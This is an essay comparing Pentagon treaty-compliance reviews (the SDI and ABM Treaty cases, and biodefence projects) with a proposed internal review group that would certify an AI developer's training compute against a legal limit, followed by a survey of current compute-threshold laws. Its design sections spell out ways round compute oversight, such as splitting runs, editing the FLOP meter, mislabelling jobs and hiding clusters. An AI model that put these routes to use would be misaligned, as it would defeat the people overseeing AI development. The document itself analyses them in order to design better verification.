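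The treaty didn't restrict research, so the reviewers needed to know where research ended. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1991 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) put the boundary at the field testing of a prototype, because the other side's satellites and similar means could not necessarily detect a prototype being built. The treaty's limits therefore began to apply at roughly the point where outsiders could begin to observe the work. The department's own procedure started earlier, since a project that raised a compliance question needed clearance before anyone built a prototype.

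The 1991 report lists the results by project, which makes it an unusually detailed public record of an internal compliance review.

| Status in May 1991 | Projects | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for the rest of fiscal 1991 and for 1992 | 11 major field experiments | Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small interceptors in space, cleared only through its tenth flight |
| Approved for later years | 7 major experiments, one of them since cancelled | some to return for review once better defined |
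| Approved data collection | 15 smaller activities | none listed |
| Not yet approved | 8 entries, including the THAAD interceptor | most not defined well enough to review |
| Refused | none listed | none listed |

The reviewers gave approval in stages. They had cleared some flight experiments with a lightweight interceptor called LEAP, but had not yet approved flights three to six. The department needed another review before it could add features of a newer interceptor to one series of tests. An experiment called Starlab had been approved and then cancelled, and its less capable replacement still needed its own review. This suggests that the reviewers assessed particular flights and designs rather than approving the programme as a whole.

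The absence of refusals is harder to interpret. It could mean that reviewers approve everything, or that engineers change tests before submitting them. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* gives one example of a change. At that White House discussion, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that the structure of the programme was already doing harm. He said the space experiment Delta 181 had originally been an intercept and was "now redesigned to miss".

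This is good evidence that the treaty affected the design of a test, since Weinberger disliked the restriction and had no reason to invent the example. He didn't say whether the review group had demanded the change or the engineers had made it before being asked. But designers may learn much from a deliberate miss that they would learn from a hit, so the department might have kept to the treaty's wording and still made progress towards the prohibited system.

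The same problem arose with Zenith Star, a plan to test a chemical laser in space. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1989), a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that the department had found the experiment compliant with the treaty even on its restrictive reading. In its summary, the GAO neither endorsed nor rejected that finding. It reported that the laser had been built but had not yet produced a beam, so the department was judging a design rather than a working device. Two years later, the experiment was on the approved list for later years under the name Star Lite.

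A space laser experiment could pass a compliance review because of how the department classified experiments. A compliance appendix to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987) used three categories of permitted work, which later reviews kept: (1) laboratory work, (2) field tests of devices that were not components of a missile defence, and (3) field tests of components at fixed sites on land. A laser in space could fit only the second category, and only if it couldn't do the job of a real component. Whether a device is a component depends on its power, its accuracy and what it has to do in the test, information that the department had and the Soviet Union mostly lacked.

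### The 1985 reinterpretation

While the reviewers were applying the treaty to individual tests, more senior officials reinterpreted it. The change concerned defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, which hardly existed as weapons in 1972. Under the traditional reading, a party could develop and test these defences only at fixed sites on land. Under the new one, it could do so anywhere, including in space, and would need further agreement with the other side only to deploy them. A paper published by the Office of the Historian shows that officials called the broader reading the "legally correct interpretation", and that SDI had been planned to fit the narrower one.

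McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that the new reading "came to light" as officials explored the treaty and the negotiating record for the boundaries of the SDI programme. Their search for the treaty's meaning thus began with the programme it would constrain. This doesn't prove that the new reading was wrong, but a party that interprets its own obligations while looking for room to act will tend to interpret them permissively.

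The argument started at once. Irish's *SDI and the ABM Treaty* quotes the columnist Anthony Lewis, who wrote that for 13 years everyone had understood the treaty to outlaw space-based systems, and that it was now claimed to mean the opposite. Philip Kunsberg, a Pentagon official, defended the change and suggested that the old reading was the mistake, saying he had been astonished by the gap between what the treaty said and what people attributed to it.

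The government's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, wanted to keep the existing limits. Nitze (1985) advised assuring Congress and the allies that SDI would not grow beyond the programme already reported to Congress, because SDI depended on their support. In October 1985, Reagan decided in the White House's *NSDD 192* that the broader interpretation was "fully justified", but that the programme did not need to be restructured to use it as long as it received the support it needed.

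That condition left the restraint open to revision. Weinberger later asked the president to restructure SDI immediately to follow the broader reading, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*. Outside the administration, the Heritage Foundation report *Weighing the Evidence* (Holmes and Weinrod, 1987) argued that the treaty permitted a strategic defence system. That same year, Senator Sam Nunn, chair of the Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating and ratification records and rejected the broader reading.

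Congress settled the practical question in the defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989, which barred spending on missile defence tests that were not consistent with those described in the April 1987 report. That is why the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, in its report four years later, assured Congress that no approved experiment fell outside the 1987 categories. The same chapter still stated the broader interpretation as the treaty's meaning. The Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

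A change in how the treaty was interpreted could have reversed a reviewer's finding without any change in the facts. The narrow reading prohibits testing a laser in space if it is powerful enough to serve as a component, while the broad reading allows it. Even an entirely honest reviewer would have to clear such a test once the General Counsel had adopted the broad reading. The written procedure does not protect against this. In this case the protection came from Congress, which controlled the money, and from the allies, whose support the White House wanted to keep.

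### What the Soviet Union and Congress could check

The ABM Treaty relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites, for verification. Soviet analysts could observe a launch and often its result, but they couldn't read the American rationale for treating a device as less than a component. *Compliance With the ABM Treaty*, a book chapter on Soviet and American missile defence, points out that a public accusation may be a serious warning based on firm evidence, or the accusing government may be preparing an excuse to leave the treaty.

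Congress saw more, because the law required a compliance statement each year. The government's case for its process rests largely on this record. The department said it had an effective system with named offices responsible for oversight, that every SDI field test needed approval, and that changes to an approved experiment had to be submitted for review. The lists in the 1991 report support the claim that the department examined individual tests.

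The White House's *NSDD 172*, an earlier directive on how to present SDI, instructed officials to emphasise consistently that the research was "wholly compatible" with the treaty. Reviewers who found a violation would have contradicted a public position that the president had ordered officials to defend. There is no evidence in the record that this changed a particular finding, but it made a finding of violation harder to reach.

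In the 1990s the argument shifted from individual tests to the purpose of the programme. According to a statement in *Senate Hearing 105-199*, a White House official wrote in 1995 that the plan for a national missile defence complied with the treaty. The administration later said that only the development phase would comply and that the deployed system might require changes to the treaty. In its request for proposals, the department told contractors that the deployed system did not have to comply. After a successful intercept, USIA (1999) reported that Walter Slocombe, the under secretary for policy, nevertheless maintained that the development programme had complied and would continue to do so.

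Both statements could be true. If reviewers consider only whether the next test is allowed, they can approve every step towards a system that the treaty prohibits. The United States resolved the conflict by withdrawing from the treaty. President Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect the following June. Pete Aldridge, then the under secretary for acquisition, led the office that certified compliance while the treaty was in force. According to DVIDS, the military's news service, he explained that test silos planned for Alaska could serve as an emergency missile defence once the restrictions ended.

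### Biodefence: projects that outsiders could not see

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It allows research for protective purposes, which sometimes requires knowing how an attacker would proceed. A country may hold dangerous agents in types and quantities that a peaceful or protective purpose justifies. But the convention bans weapons and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, with no separate exception for defensive study.

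The Department of the Air Force has put far less effort into complying with the Biological Weapons Convention than with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the biological convention has no inspectors, while the chemical one allows inspections at short notice. Under the Air Force's instruction, a team of specialists must reach a base facing a chemical challenge inspection within 12 hours. The Air Force trains these specialists every year and holds regular exercises. For the biological convention, the instruction only requires commands to provide information on defensive research when headquarters asks. The convention's members exchange data on such research each year, but the instruction describes the exchange as voluntary. Other rules, such as the department-wide directive, still apply to biological work.

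In September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad of *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse and some other parts, in a project called Clear Vision. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, to learn how easily terrorists might do the same, in a project called Bacchus. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real germs. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned the third project, Jefferson, to reproduce a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described and test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

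The Bush administration said all three were defensive and fully consistent with the convention. That claim is strongest for the vaccine experiment, which involved an agent that already existed elsewhere and a vaccine that American soldiers were receiving. The Pentagon had not yet made the strain when the story appeared, and officials said legal and interagency reviews would come first. To that extent, an internal procedure was holding up a sensitive project until someone had reviewed it.

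Clear Vision was a harder case. Some officials in the Clinton administration had thought that building even an incomplete bomb might violate the convention under its separate clause on weapons. The project's supporters replied that the builders wanted to understand a threat and had no hostile purpose. The government resolved this legal disagreement in private and in its own favour. The department's directive covered the two Pentagon projects but not the CIA's, so an agency could have escaped the compliance review group simply because it was outside the department.

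Other countries could not judge the projects, because the United States had left them out of its annual declarations under the convention and a small laboratory or factory looks unremarkable from a satellite. The public learned of the work from journalists and their sources inside the government. Critics, including former officials, argued that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had secretly built a model germ bomb and a germ factory. Whether a government would accept the same reasoning from another country is a fair test of how it interprets its own obligations.

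### The Department of Homeland Security

After the anthrax letters in autumn 2001, the United States greatly expanded its biodefence research. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, took responsibility for a new laboratory centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The centre's work includes threat characterisation, which means studying how an attacker might produce or spread a biological agent and how well existing defences would work.

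The department adopted a procedure much like the Pentagon's. A specialist compliance office screens research projects before they start, and a compliance review group of senior officials considers the difficult ones. This is better than letting project managers alone decide what to refer, because the screening also covers work they may regard as routine. However, the department that wants the research still makes the final judgment.

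Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel criticised the plans for the centre soon after they became known. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, and Spertzel had searched for biological weapons in Iraq as a United Nations inspector. They warned that some of the proposed work could amount to developing weapons under the guise of assessing threats. They also worried that the secrecy and subject matter would lead other governments to begin similar programmes.

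Officials answered that the work was defensive, that it used small quantities and that guesses about an attacker's abilities would be a poor basis for vaccines and detectors. This is a serious argument, since a defender who refuses to study a plausible weapon may choose the wrong protection. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about the reviewers. Even if the argument is right, a particular experiment may have gone further than defence required, and the compliance review group's reasoning on that point is not public.

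The United States has since made more of the programme public. In 2010 it began to publish its annual declarations under the convention, which describe the main biodefence facilities and their research. The State Department also sends Congress a yearly report on compliance with arms control agreements. In the section on the United States itself, the department regularly concludes that American activities met the country's obligations, partly on the basis of the internal review procedures. This gives a foreign reader a second official assurance but little new evidence. The reports are much more useful when they name facilities and activities that others can check against other information.

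### A British comparison

The closest publicly described British procedure is the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon or method of warfare. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out these reviews while the ministry is developing or buying the weapon. They consider the treaties that bind Britain as well as the general laws of war, but the ministry doesn't publish individual results.

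The American services also have lawyers who review weapons, separately from the arms control procedure. The British review concentrates on the weapon, so it is a weaker model for judging a research experiment or a series of tests. However, the lawyers who carry it out are outside the team buying the weapon. The British review doesn't give outsiders a better way to check the conclusion, so both countries face the same objection.

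### Cases that never reach the record

The available cases can't show how often the American process succeeds. Missile defence and biodefence attracted attention because they were politically important and somebody disputed the findings. An ordinary review of a radar or a training exercise leaves no public record, whether the reviewers did it well or badly. The 1991 report to Congress was an unclassified version, and the minutes that mention Delta 181 became public only long after the meeting.

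Some of the review process's successes and failures go unrecorded. If a Navy lawyer informally tells an engineer that a proposed test would break a treaty, and the engineer drops it, the process has worked, but no compliance review group hears of it. A prohibited project that nobody refers for review also produces no file. Calculating the share of violations that the process catches would require knowing how many there were, including those that everyone involved kept quiet about.

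Declassification reveals more about questions the reviewers considered than about questions nobody raised, because the latter leave no documents to release. Declassified documents can show what the reviewers considered and whether a lawyer dissented. The public learned of Clear Vision and Bacchus only after both had ended. A historian counting the known disputes in the summer of 2001 would have missed them, and might have concluded from their absence that the reviews were working.

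## A compliance review group inside an AI developer

An AI developer could copy the outline of the Pentagon's procedure fairly directly. Staff would ask for clearance before a large training run, colleagues from several departments would review the plan, and an executive would sign a certificate at the end. Making the certificate credible would be harder, because everyone involved works for the company that wants the model.

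### What published proposals already cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the checking to governments and a new international technical body. Outside authorities would have to approve and monitor every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Each country would also register its chip clusters above the capacity of 16 H100 chips and update the register at least every 90 days. The technical body could check how the chips are used by asking a cluster's operator to declare its workloads and then having some of the work repeated. A review group inside the company could prepare that declaration or check it before it is submitted. The draft's article on chip use doesn't specify who should do either.

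*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would approve a model's passage through each of five phases, including the step from planning to training. A developer's internal review group would have less to decide under this system, because it could prepare the application but couldn't approve the training run.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes the database behind such a report. It would record the chip-hours each job used (one chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour), along with the type of work, the user, the chip,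 the model and the data. The paper aims to move compute away from research that makes models more capable, so it doesn't calculate a FLOP total for each model, but a review group could use the same records.

These proposals specify records, auditors and outside approval. The review group described below is a design based on the Pentagon's procedure rather than a published proposal, and its numbers are invented.

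### Who would be in the group

| Pentagon | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Treaty Manager, who can chair the group | Agreement manager, who chairs the group and keeps a list of all large runs |
| General Counsel's office, which interprets the treaty | Company lawyers, who apply the counting rule |
| Policy office, which knows the negotiating positions | Staff who deal with the authority that enforces the limit |
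| Joint Chiefs' staff, who give military advice | Infrastructure, security and research staff, who give technical advice |
| The armed service that wants a test | The team that wants the run, which presents its case but has no seat |
| Clearance before any activity that raises a compliance issue | Clearance before any job above a set size, and whenever staff are in doubt |
| Dissenting views, which go with the recommendation | The same, with a written answer from the executive |
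| Under secretary, who certifies | Chief executive, who certifies |

The technical members know things a lawyer couldn't learn from the paperwork. Infrastructure engineers know which chips the company has and what ran on them. A researcher can tell whether two jobs that look separate are stages of the same training run. The security team controls who can alter the logs, so it can judge how much the group should trust the logs.

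The chief executive is the best available person to sign the certification. The head of research could stop a run but has the strongest motive to let it continue. The company's chief lawyer has less to gain but may not have the authority to stop it. The chief executive has that authority and can't later claim that another department was responsible.

The Pentagon's rule about seeking clearance in case of doubt would need a numerical threshold at an AI developer, because engineers there start new jobs all day. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, could refuse any job above 10²³ FLOP (about 70,000 H100 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation) unless it carries a clearance number from the group. A team could get round this by splitting a large run into small jobs, so the scheduler would also have to add up the compute of all jobs that continue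 from the same saved weights.

### One run, from the plan to the signature

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, as before, and the agreement also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if a supplier generated it. A developer wants to train a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2×10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. The research team expects post-training to add 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP and bought synthetic data to add 0.3×10²⁴, for a total of 8.5×10²⁴.

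The infrastructure member warns that the true total could be up to 5 per cent higher than the recorded one. The group therefore recommends a stop level of 9.5×10²⁴, because a total 5 per cent higher would be 9.98×10²⁴, just inside the limit. The chief executive approves the run on that basis. The approval specifies the model size, the amount of data, the counting formula, the chips and the stop level, so that everyone can later tell whether the team kept to the plan.

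The main run needs about 5.05 million chip-hours, or 6,000 chips for 35 days. The scheduler would halt it at a budget of 5.1 million. The budget isn't enough by itself, because chip-hours measure time rather than arithmetic. If the engineers raised utilisation from 40 to 45 per cent, the same budget would allow about 8.2×10²⁴ FLOP instead of 7.3×10²⁴. The developer therefore also needs a meter, a program that multiplies the tokens in each training step by the operations per token and keeps a running total for the whole project. Training stops when either the budget runs out or the meter reaches 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

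The meter takes its token counts from the training code, so an engineer who can edit the code can make the meter undercount. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a possible solution in which AI chips would issue signed measurements of the computation in a training run. Until such chips are in use, the group can compare the meter's total with the chip-hours recorded by the scheduler. If the comparison implies a utilisation of 30 per cent when similar runs reach 40, either the cluster is performing badly or the meter is missing a quarter of the computation.

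On day 20, the researchers see that the model is still improving and ask for 11 trillion tokens. This change raises the estimate to 9.22×10²⁴, which is still below the stop level, and most of the group is willing to agree. The security member objects that the figure for synthetic data is only the supplier's estimate. If the supplier used twice as much, the total would be 9.52×10²⁴, slightly above the stop level.

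The member writes a dissent, and the agreement manager sends it to the chief executive with the majority's recommendation. The chief executive allows 10.5 trillion tokens instead and gives the reasons in writing. The scheduler then gets a new budget. Training continues under the original approval during the review, since the team won't reach 10 trillion tokens until day 35. The review therefore causes the company almost no disruption, so the usual excuse for skipping it doesn't apply.

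| 10²⁴ FLOP | Original plan | Request | Approved change | Final record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 7.20 | 7.92 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| Post-training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Bought synthetic data | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 8.50 | 9.22 | 8.86 | 9.06 |
| Total if the supplier's estimate is half the true figure | 8.80 | 9.52 | 9.16 | n/a |

The supplier's records eventually show 0.4×10²⁴, so the dissenting member was partly right. The final total is 9.06×10²⁴, or 9.51×10²⁴ with the 5 per cent margin. If the meter had reached the stop level, the scheduler would have saved the model and halted training. Nobody on the research team should be able to raise that level without a new review, because using another 2 or 3 per cent of compute will look most harmless when the model is nearly finished.

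**Reconciling the logs with the chips.** So far the group has checked one run. To certify that there was no other run, it has to account for the rest of the company's chips. The developer owns 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. According to the logs, 5.3 million went to the main run, 1.5 million to post-training, 9 million to serving customers, 3 million to smaller experiments and 2 million to repairs and idle time. That leaves 0.8 million chip-hours unexplained.

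The missing hours are less than 4 per cent of the total, but at 40 per cent utilisation they could have supplied 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP. If someone used them to train the same model further, the model's true total would be about 10.2×10²⁴ FLOP, over the limit. The group shouldn't recommend certification until it has found the missing hours, perhaps in maintenance records or in the logs of a cluster that changed its software.

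Even if the logs match the chips perfectly, their labels may be wrong. If a tenth of the time labelled as serving customers was spent on training, about 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP of training would be hidden. Reviewers can sample those jobs and compare the model and data in each record with what customers were using. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their logging too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra audit measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. For this developer, an error of 6 per cent in total chip-hours would amount to about 1.8×10²⁴ FLOP. That may be accurate enough to show how a company divides its compute, but it is about twice the 0.94×10²⁴ FLOP by which the example run stayed below the limit.

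The inventory may also be incomplete. Lifland points out that a company can get around almost any such restriction by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. The group should therefore compare the inventory with purchase invoices, cloud bills and the accounts of subsidiaries. This will probably reveal a forgotten rental contract, but it is much less likely to reveal one that the finance department agreed to conceal.

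After the chief executive signs, the company has to keep the evidence, including the training code, the logs, the supplier's records, the group's minutes and any dissents. Saved copies of the model are especially useful, because an inspector could restart training from one and check whether the result matches the next copy. A complete copy of this model, including the training algorithm's running values, takes up roughly 1.7 terabytes. Daily copies of the 37-day main run would need about 60 terabytes of storage, which costs very little compared with the run.

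### What the certificate should state

The certificate should name the limit, the edition of the counting rule and the dates it covers. It should give the upper estimate of the largest model's total training compute, which in the example is 9.51×10²⁴ FLOP, and identify any part of that total that the company estimated rather than measured. It should also state that no other run or abandoned branch, on the company's own chips or anyone else's, exceeded the limit.

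A broader counting rule could reverse the result. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a developer uses upstream of the final system, partly to close loopholes such as distillation. If the 3 million chip-hours of smaller experiments all contributed to the example model, they would add about 4.3×10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilisation, bringing the total to 13.3×10²⁴ FLOP, well over the limit.

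The certificate should also report how the review went, including the number of plan changes and written dissents and whether the chief executive overruled the group. An outsider learns little from a single dissent, but a group that has reviewed 50 runs without any dissent has either been very lucky or not reviewed them carefully.

The certificate shouldn't include the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" unless it also describes what the signatory did to find out. Otherwise, the phrase gives executives a reason not to ask. The certificate also shouldn't claim that the model is safe, since the group has only checked how much computation was used to train it.

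Some details would help competitors. They could infer from the number of parameters and tokens how the developer balanced model size against the amount of data, and from utilisation how well its engineers run a cluster. The public certificate can omit these details, along with the model's design and the content of the training data. The authority would receive the exact calculation in a confidential annex. Scher and colleagues would go further and let the technical body's staff see the training data of monitored runs, under restrictions that include logging to guard against leaks.

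The developer can still commit publicly to records that it keeps secret. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the certificate includes hashes of the logs, an inspector who obtains the logs years later can tell whether anyone has changed them since the certificate was signed. The hashes can't show that the logs were accurate when it was signed.

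### Where the comparison with the Pentagon breaks down

The Pentagon's reviewers work for a government that signed the treaty and usually wants the other side to keep it too, while a developer's reviewers work for a company that would gain from a larger training run and may never have wanted the limit. The difference is one of degree, because the armed forces also want weapons that a treaty restricts, as the disputes over missile defence showed. But in those disputes, Congress could cut off funding and the Soviet Union could watch the launches by satellite.

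A developer has weaker versions of both checks. Its board can control the budget, but directors generally answer to investors who profit from a better model. A few AI companies have boards with wider duties. Rival developers have a strong incentive to expose a violation, but a prohibited training run looks much like a permitted one from outside the company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regulatory regimes it reviews has an independent technical mechanism to verify that reported training compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed all relevant runs.

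Reviewers at a developer are also easier to remove. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, argues this about the specialists whom AI companies hire to stop their models from helping people build chemical weapons. Their work is much like that of international inspectors, but they answer to the chief executive and board of a company in a competitive market, who can overrule or dismiss them. Compute reviewers would be in the same position. Unlike Pentagon lawyers, many would probably also own shares in their employer.

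A developer should be easier to control than a defence ministry in one respect, because a company is subject to national law. The authority can settle what the counting rule means, demand the records and prosecute the person who signed the certificate. The Reagan administration, by contrast, could declare a broader reading of its own treaty obligations justified, although it kept its missile defence programme within the narrower one. But legal powers only help if the government wants to enforce the limit. A government that sees its leading developer as an advantage over other countries may be content with the certificate, and then the reviewers, the company and the state all have the same reason not to look closely.

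Competition may explain why developers abandon safety commitments better than bad faith does. According to Sofi, Anthropic dropped a commitment in February 2026 to pause development if it couldn't show adequate safety measures before its models crossed a capability threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A compute limit that binds every developer would remove much of this pressure, but only for a company that believes its rivals' certificates of compliance.

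### Review bodies that AI companies already have

The White House accord of September 2026 comes closest to an industry-wide model. An internal team at each company is to check whether its safety controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the team's findings and those of an outside auditor go to an independent committee of the board. The team could thus bypass the chief executive, an option the Pentagon's directive doesn't give its reviewers.

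The team has much less power than this structure might suggest. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control, and none includes the power to halt a training run. The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public, might punish a developer for breaking a public promise. The same argument would apply to a false compute certificate, but only after someone discovered it was false.

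Individual companies had review bodies before the accord. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. In September 2024, OpenAI also gave a board committee the authority to delay a model's release. The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's safety policy left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. These arrangements deal with what a model can do, so they would need new powers to enforce a compute limit. The power to delay a release would come too late, because a developer would break the limit during training.

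A researcher who has since left Google DeepMind drafted the most detailed design for such a body, to fit Google's internal constraints. The design covers government contracts for AI. One of its two standards prohibits the use of force without appropriate human control, and the other prohibits profiling people who aren't already under investigation. When the researcher published the design, no major cloud provider had adopted anything comparable.

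A seven-member body would review contracts against these standards. At least four members would come from AI research, and only two from the teams that sell to or work with governments. The body could delay a contract it found non-compliant, but not block it permanently. The signing would wait until the chief scientist or the chief executive either took corrective action or explained in writing why the company was going ahead. All the company's AI staff would get a yearly report of how often this had happened, without the reasons.

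Several of its rules would suit a compute review group. An employee could ask whether a project complied, and if leadership had overruled the reviewers, the company couldn't require that employee to keep working on it. This matters because a large training run needs skilled engineers who can easily find other jobs. The reviewers' only binding veto would be over changes to the monitoring systems that detect violations. A compute group needs the same veto over changes to the meter and the scheduler, because a team that can adjust them can bypass the reviewers.

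Other parts would transfer badly. A contract could proceed if the body raised no objection within its review period, normally ten working days. A training run near a limit should instead need the body's explicit approval. One of the company's lawyers would attend every discussion so that the records were covered by legal privilege and a court couldn't force the company to hand them over. The company could then disclose only the reviews that helped its case. An agreement on compute would have to prevent this by giving the authority a right to the whole archive.

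### Making the reviewers harder to overrule

A compute review group could report directly to a committee of the board, as the accord's internal teams are meant to do. The chief executive then couldn't hide a dissent from the directors. But the example run lasted 37 days, and many boards meet only a few times a year. The directors would also depend on the same logs as the reviewers. The Google framework included a right to take serious disputes to the board, but as a concession to trade away in negotiations. Under that design the committee wouldn't have to act on what it received.

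Protected tenure would help reviewers who fear for their jobs. The Google framework gives members staggered two-year terms and bars managers from holding their service against them in pay and promotion decisions. The chief scientist could still remove a member by giving the other members a written explanation. A compute agreement could require the company to send that explanation to the authority and to pay reviewers in cash instead of shares. Even with these protections, most reviewers will return to ordinary jobs under managers whose projects they may have delayed.

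Outside members wouldn't have that problem, and they could recognise a habit that insiders have stopped noticing. But it is difficult to decide who should choose them. Few people understand large training runs well enough to question an engineer's account of one, and many of those people have worked for a developer or hope to. RAND describes one possible model for AI security, an industry-led consortium that certifies compliant firms. A similar body could employ the outside members, so that no single developer could end their contracts. It would still depend on the industry for its income and would see only the projects that each company chose to reveal.

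Personal liability changes the executive's incentives rather than the reviewers'. A chief executive who could go to prison for a false certificate has a reason to read the dissents and to want a wide safety margin. But if prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew the total was wrong, the executive is safer not knowing. The law could avoid this by making it an offence to sign before the group has reconciled the logs with the chip inventory, whatever the total turns out to be. If somebody else had removed a cluster from the inventory, an executive who had the reconciliation done honestly would still sign a false certificate but commit no offence.

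## What AI developers report about their training today

No developer yet has to certify that it stayed under a compute limit, so there are no such certificates to examine. Several laws impose duties once a model's training compute passes a threshold, and they rely on the developer to calculate that compute. Developers have also made voluntary statements about their training, especially in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused parts of it. These reports are the closest available evidence of what a company will say about its own training when outsiders can't check.

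### Laws that rely on the developer's count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A provider that mistakenly counts its compute as below the threshold therefore files nothing, so the Commission has no notification to check. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers notify the Commission when they commit the chips for pre-training, and they ask for clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be at that point that it will pass the threshold.

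The European Commission can demand an AI model's technical documentation, which must state the training compute and the training time. It can also ask for access to the source code and appoint experts to evaluate the model. It has been able to fine providers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests only since August 2026, so it has had little time to bring a case.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. None of these documents has to give the compute total, because the total is only used to decide whether the law applies. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic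 risk and how the company manages it, but a false compute total might not count as a statement about either.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The most direct questions about training came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. With a list of such clusters, the government could have asked what ran on each one, including those with no reported training runs.

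In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

| Rule | Trigger | Who counts | Who may check | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
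|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Developer | Attorney general, by suing | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Developer | New state office; attorney general, by suing | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
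| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | Developer | Department of Commerce | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |

Trump restored some federal oversight of AI in June 2026 with an order that lets the government review powerful models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft that the industry had resisted. But examining a finished model doesn't reveal how much compute was used to train it.

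Illinois will require audits from 2028, but California's SB 53 does not require them. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. An audit can improve the evidence on safety without improving the evidence on compute. If the auditor is checking whether a company follows its own safety framework, the FLOP total matters only when someone disputes whether the law covers the model. To verify compute, the auditor would also need to see the runs that the developer classified as below the threshold, because the developer files nothing for those.

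For now, the threshold laws probably work well enough for the largest developers, whose flagship models are so far above 10²⁵ FLOP that a counting error wouldn't change their status. We can learn much less from them about companies near a threshold, and a compute limit would put the leading developers in that position too.

### Published totals and outside estimates

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that training the model took 3.14×10²³ FLOP. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Meta still published a total for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but by then few leading developers disclosed their training compute. Erben and colleagues found that, among companies with specialised reasoning models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared detailed information about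 its training methods or use of compute. They based much of their advice to the EU on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

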